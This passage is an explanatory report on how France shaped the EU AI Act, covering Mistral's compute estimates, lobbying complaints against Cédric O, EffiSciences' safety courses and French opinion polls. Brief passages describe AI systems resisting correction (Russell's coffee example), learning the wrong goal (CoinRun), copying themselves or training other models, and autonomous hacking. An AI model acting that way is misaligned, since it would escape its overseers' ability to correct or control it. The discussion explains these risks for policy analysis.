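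The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from most of the documentation requirements, but they must still follow the copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models classed as posing systemic risk.

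A common rule of thumb shows where Mistral stood:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Mistral 7B has roughly 7 billion parameters. Mistral did not disclose the number of training tokens, so the figure used here is an assumed 2 trillion, the amount Meta used for Llama 2.

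6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

That is about 1/120 of the threshold. Even with 8 trillion tokens it would be about 1/30, and Mistral would have needed about 240 trillion to reach the threshold. The strictest rules therefore did not apply to the model Mistral had released when it campaigned against them, though they mattered for the larger models it hoped to build.

In the compromise, France gave up its voluntary code, and the Parliament gave up having independent experts test every foundation model before release. The threshold is the part of the law closest to the extinction argument, because it applies to a model whatever its purpose. The final text does not use the word "extinction", but it reflects the worry behind the extinction statement. The systemic risks named in its preamble include loss of control over models that do not follow human intentions, and models that copy themselves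 or train other models.

O still objects to the threshold. He told the inquiry that it made no sense to regulate computing power when the same power might be used to study clouds, develop medicines or suggest cat videos. Computing power is a crude measure, and it becomes cruder as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. But the rule covers only general-purpose models, so it would not apply to a program built solely to forecast the weather. O also said that developers above the threshold had to request an authorisation, whereas the law requires them to notify the Commission.

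### The complaints about Cédric O

Former French ministers who join a company within three years of leaving office need an opinion from the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP). O asked for one when he planned his consultancy. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) approved the plan on conditions. Until May 2025, O could not lobby the ministries in charge of the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs. He also could not lobby ministers still in office who had served alongside him, or certain members of their staff. The conditions do not mention the president's office or the EU institutions.

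The authority also "suggested" that O consult it before he took a digital company as a client or bought a stake in one, and it required a new request for any new professional activity. He therefore had to submit a new request if co-founding Mistral counted as a new activity, but was only advised to consult the authority if Mistral counted as an investment and a client of the consultancy.

On 20 December 2023 Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the Sénat (2023) that O had influenced the French position to weaken the European rules, and that he had become the best advocate of the American giants, whose interests were well represented in Mistral's capital. She asked how he could also sit on the government's AI committee, and said that he had not declared Mistral to the HATVP. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, answered that policing conflicts of interest was the HATVP's job, but did not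 say whether O had declared Mistral. He denied that private interests had dictated the French position and said that the government had listened to everyone concerned.

The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023), issued three days before the trilogue broke down, allowed O to join the board of the consulting firm Artefact and repeated the limits on lobbying. Its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) concerns the education company that O later founded. Neither opinion mentions Mistral, but each covers only the job that O had asked about, so the omission doesn't prove that he hid his involvement with Mistral or that the authority accepted it.

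The HATVP confirmed in 2024 that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. No ruling against him has come to light. In February 2026 Latombe asked the authority's president, Jean Maïa, about a former digital minister who had become a shareholder, adviser and lobbyist for a well-known French AI company, without naming the minister or the company. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa announced no finding but replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its own conditions, and that it had recently adopted a plan to check on them more closely.

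French law punishes former ministers who join a company they supervised in office, but Mistral did not exist when O was minister, so this part of the suspicion is weak. The more serious question is whether he approached ministries he had agreed not to lobby. Advising Mistral on public affairs did not by itself break that condition, and none of these records documents such an approach.

### What O and Mensch said under oath

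When Chatelain suggested that O had changed his position once he worked for Mistral, O answered that it had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) and offered to send her quotations. He said he had always thought Europe's fear of risk was holding back innovation. He also told the inquiry that he regretted the EU's plan to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, especially those protecting children. His new company sells educational AI to parents, so these rules would cost him money. His support for them fits his claim that he objects only to regulating the technology itself.

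His chronology is less convincing. O said that the provisions he opposed arrived in September 2023, but the letter he helped to initiate in June already attacked rules for foundation models. The date better fits the computing threshold, which negotiators took up in the autumn. O also said that the Commission "woke up" and decided to regulate large models after Elon Musk's letter (the pause letter). Yet the Council had adopted provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, almost four months before that letter, and the Parliament had been debating them since the summer of 2022. The pause letter may have added urgency to work that was already under way.

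Mensch's testimony gives some idea of how much work European regulation creates for Mistral. He said that five of the company's 1,000 employees worked on compliance with all the overlapping European rules, including those on personal data and copyright, and called this tedious but manageable. That burden is far lighter than a ban on European language models would be. The comparison is not quite fair to the companies' letter, because the final law was lighter than the text they opposed, and Mensch said that the same burden would frighten someone starting out now.

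Mistral AI has kept up its general argument. Its policy paper for Europe calls for "simplifying regulation without sacrificing values". In June 2026 Mensch accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting regulation to stop competitors from catching up, according to Franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). A month earlier he had told the inquiry that an American rival was good at "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing), and that Mistral's models could find all the software vulnerabilities publicly credited to Anthropic's Mythos. If he is right about the vulnerabilities, the rival's warning was not a bluff and also applies to Mistral's models.

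### Whether the lobbying changed France's position

France belonged to the Council that adopted provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022. Eleven months later it opposed binding rules for foundation models. Mistral was founded between those dates, with a friend of the president as its adviser, and the government eventually made nearly the same argument as the company. This sequence is what one would expect if the lobbying worked.

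But other things had changed too. ChatGPT had made foundation models look like the industry of the future, and the Parliament had proposed stricter duties than the Council. In June, before the companies' letter, Macron was already warning against regulating first. That does not rule out O's influence, because Mistral was almost two months old by then and O could have spoken to people he had known for years. Macron's circle and O may also simply have thought alike, since O had helped make the government's digital policy until 2022.

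The available lobbying data show who had access to officials in Brussels, but the French position took shape in Paris. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. France's internal negotiating instructions from before and after April 2023, together with a list of Cédric O's contacts at the Élysée and the economy ministry, would be much better evidence.

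## Organisations, reports and polls: the safety advocates and French opinion

EffiSciences, an association started in January 2022, tried to interest students in AI safety. It also worked on biological risks and climate change, and by June 2023 it had four employees and about twenty volunteers. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, June 2023) describes the first year of its AI safety work.

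### Courses and camps

EffiSciences taught at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of the *grandes écoles*, the small and highly selective colleges that train much of France's elite. It also taught in the MVA master's programme, which Dana and colleagues call the most prestigious AI degree in the country. By their count they reached 700 students in a year, mostly through these activities:

| Activity | Times held | Students | What became of them |
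|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, a ten-day camp | 2 | 36 | 16 highly involved in AI safety |
| Turing Seminar, an accredited course | 3 | 40 | 5 seeking further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| One-day version of the seminar | 3 | 45 | No figure |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons (programming contests) | 2 | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Introductory talks | No figure | 250 | About 10 still in contact |

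The camps were the most successful. At each, two teachers and up to twenty students spent ten days in a rented house in the countryside. The students spent about seven hours a day learning to program neural networks, and eventually built a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, from scratch. In the evenings they heard talks on AI safety. The two camps cost roughly 32,000 euros, which was about 900 a head, or 2,000 for each person who became highly involved. The hackathons cost about 12,000 euros, or 4,000 for each person who became highly involved.

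Much of that difference probably comes from who attended, since a student who gives up ten days for a camp is likely to be interested already. EffiSciences tried to allow for this by estimating how much full-time work on AI safety would not have happened without it, and arrived at 3.7 full-time workers per camp. But it was judging its own results while looking for donors.

The university course recruited few people. Dana and colleagues attributed this partly to a lack of AI safety internships in France. They valued the course mainly because it gave them credibility with the universities. They advised other groups to focus on a very small number of exceptionally bright or motivated people. This plan was meant to produce researchers and would not have done much to change public opinion.

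The pause letter and the extinction statement had made news without help from EffiSciences, which did not start the French press debate. By June 2023 it had explained its general approach in several French media outlets, but said it had not yet had the chance to discuss AI risk there in depth. It hoped to do so now that newspapers were regularly running articles and op-eds on the subject.

### What EffiSciences taught about the danger

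EffiSciences' *An overview of AI risks*, from the summer of 2023, quotes the extinction statement near the top, but much of the document concerns more familiar problems. It covers deliberate misuse, such as fraud and mass surveillance, then loss of control, which is the part closest to the extinction argument, and then effects on society as a whole, such as biased language models and unemployment.

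One of its examples is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. A program rewarded for collecting the coin may learn to look for coins or only to run to the end. Both earn the same reward, so the developers cannot tell which it has learned until somebody moves the coin. The extinction argument assumes that far more capable systems could also pass their tests after learning the wrong goal.

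The document quotes Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to explain why such a system might resist correction. It describes this as a future problem and says that the difficulty of controlling advanced systems is very uncertain. CoinRun shows that a program can learn the wrong goal, but not that it would resist having that goal corrected.

The document cites LeCun twice, once without naming him. EffiSciences recalled that "some notable AI scientists" had said in January 2022 that even a "GPT5000" could not work out what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. The prediction was LeCun's, and ChatGPT gave the right answer within a year. The document also quotes him by name as saying that machines will certainly become smarter than people. This was a clever use of a critic, but the failed prediction mostly shows that experts are bad at guessing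 what AI will be able to do, which should also make people cautious about predictions of catastrophe.

EffiSciences predicted that language models would probably make fully autonomous hacking possible, though in 2023 it thought they still lagged in planning and in acting on their own. The break-in at Hugging Face three years later confirmed the prediction.

### The groups around EffiSciences

Siméon Campos of SaferAI, who had signed the pause letter, helped Dana and colleagues with their account. The French safety groups were small, so the same few names kept appearing.

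The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris organisation, grew out of the same work. It dates its beginnings to the creation of the ML4Good camps, and it took on the courses at ENS Ulm and in the MVA programme. It also works on AI governance, which EffiSciences had mostly meant to leave to others in 2023. EffiSciences' choice helps explain why companies were much more visible than safety advocates in the fight over the AI Act.

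PauseAI, an international network whose French branch is called Pause IA, prefers to demonstrate. Levy (2026) reports in *IA avancée* that its activists took their warnings to the European Parliament in Brussels in September 2026. Didier Coeurnelle, the coordinator of its Belgian branch, said Anthropic put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10%. Two weeks earlier, Saillofest (2026) had reported the same figure in *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* as the view of one of the company's leading engineers. If that was his source, Coeurnelle attributed an employee's opinion to the company.

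### The charge that the fear came from Silicon Valley

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some of its donors, including technology billionaires, fund work on extinction risks, so French critics could present the fear of extinction as something Californian philanthropists had exported.

Pajot (2024), in *Les risques de l’IA*, made a broader version of this criticism. Benjamin Pajot, a researcher at the French international relations institute Ifri, had previously worked on digital questions at the foreign ministry's policy planning centre. He described two main schools of thought about the future of AI, one enthusiastic and one alarmist, and traced both to Silicon Valley. He thought that many leading figures in the industry, whatever they said about the danger, mainly wanted to keep developing AI. One of their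 strategies, he said, was to draw regulators' attention towards long-term risks. He was more concerned about disinformation, cyberattacks, war, inequality and the environment, which he called "le grand perdant" (the big loser).

EffiSciences' teaching fits the charge fairly well. It modelled its camp on an American one and adapted its course from an English-language curriculum on AI safety. Its speakers included Russell and Nate Soares, both from Berkeley. EffiSciences doesn't mention effective altruism in its account, but AI and biological risks are two of the movement's favourite causes, and the movement also habitually makes "counterfactual" estimates of impact. EffiSciences doesn't say who paid either, so its account supports the claim about imported ideas much better than the claim about imported money.

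But the other side of the French dispute had similar origins. Mistral's founders had trained at Google DeepMind and Meta, and LeCun was working for Meta in New York. If a Californian origin discredits the fear of AI, it also discredits much of the hope. Pajot treated the two consistently, and included LeCun's new age of Enlightenment among the grand promises he set out to examine. By 2023 ideas were also spreading from France, and groups in Switzerland and Germany were copying the French camps.

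Safety advocates answered the complaint about distraction by arguing that concerns about present harms and long-term risks belong together. Dana and colleagues acknowledged that research on AI ethics was better established in French universities than research on AI safety, and they wanted the two fields to cooperate. EffiSciences' overview includes bias and unemployment, but listing them took little effort, and the group's camps concentrated on safety. The AI Act is better evidence against the complaint. Negotiators added duties for the most powerful models and kept the rules for uses such as recruitment, so in this case attention to long-term risks did not push present ones out of the law.

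### The government's committee

In September 2023 the French government set up a committee on generative AI. Senator Morin-Desailly criticised Cédric O's membership because of his ties to Mistral. But according to his biography at PRAIRIE, O played a key role in drafting the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act while he was a minister, so the government had a reason to want his advice apart from his friendship with the president.

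The committee's report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* (AI: our ambition for France), came out in March 2024, three months after the deal on the AI Act, so it cannot have shaped the French position in the trilogue. Any influence the committee had on that position must have come from its members' conversations with officials in the autumn.

### What French people told pollsters

In September 2026 the polling company Public First asked people in France, the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and Spain how great a risk advanced AI posed of destroying humanity. It was working for the news organisation Politico and questioned 2,094 adults in France, online, between 13 and 15 September. Levy reported the French results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) has the American ones, which are remarkably similar:

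| Answer | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of humanity is almost certain | 12.2% | 17% |
| The risk is significant | 23.5% | 20% |
| The risk is moderate | 26.6% | 26% |
| Pause development of advanced AI | 48.3% | 48% |
| Continue development | 33.4% | 31% |
| Industry leaders who warn of extinction mean it | 49.2% | About half |
| Their warnings are marketing | 25.4% | 26% |

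The first three French figures add up to the 62.3% that made the headlines. Only 6.3% ruled out any danger. Loupia (2026) reports in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* that people in Germany and Spain were clearly less worried.

The headline figure depends heavily on people who answered "moderate", a word one person may use for a risk of one in a hundred and another for one in three. Without that group, the French total falls to 35.7%. In the American version of the question about a pause, the option to pause described AI as already "good enough", so people could choose it because they were satisfied with the tools they had, without fearing extinction. The decimals mean little, since the American sample was about the same size as the French one and had a margin of error of 2.2 points.

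A survey published a few weeks earlier suggests that many of these opinions are not firm. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reported that between 41% and 45% of people in France and four other European countries gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Across continental Europe, 35% said that AI was already harming society. French people who are undecided about AI are unlikely to be convinced that it will kill them, but many may still choose "moderate" when a pollster asks about extinction.

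Public First also asked its questions in an unusual month. Levy reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic on 8 September, saying that AI development was out of control. Around the middle of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated a call for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, also backed a slowdown. In October, *L'IA a gagné les marchés* (Puel, 2026) introduced another poll, on what the magazine *Le Grand Continent* called the "grand retournement" (great reversal) against AI. If opinion did turn that sharply, the 2026 figures are a poor guide to what French people thought in 2023.

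The poll results bear on some of the arguments from 2023 that are still going on. About a quarter of French people suspect, as LeCun and Mensch do, that the warnings are a kind of marketing, but twice as many think the people giving them are sincere. Suspicion is higher among those aged 25 to 34, at 34.2%. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, called the results a classic technology panic that should fade as people gain experience of AI. The youngest adults don't fit this explanation. Only 4.8% of French people aged 18 to 24 never use AI, compared with 22% of all adults, yet 55.3% of this age group want a pause, more than in any other.

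Macron's voters may not agree with him either. Among supporters of his alliance, Ensemble, 50.6% wanted to pause the most advanced models, slightly more than among supporters of the far-right Rassemblement national. In 2025, shortly after Macron used a Paris summit to call for Europe to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", YouGov's *European Political Monthly* asked people in France and six other EU countries whether effective regulation mattered more than encouraging AI's development. At least 55% in every country said it did.

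But Public First no longer found a majority in France when it asked whether people would let their country fall behind others in exchange for safer and more responsible AI. Among French respondents, 42.6% said yes and 40.2% said no. Half of the men said no, compared with 31% of the women. In Britain and Canada, about 53% said yes.
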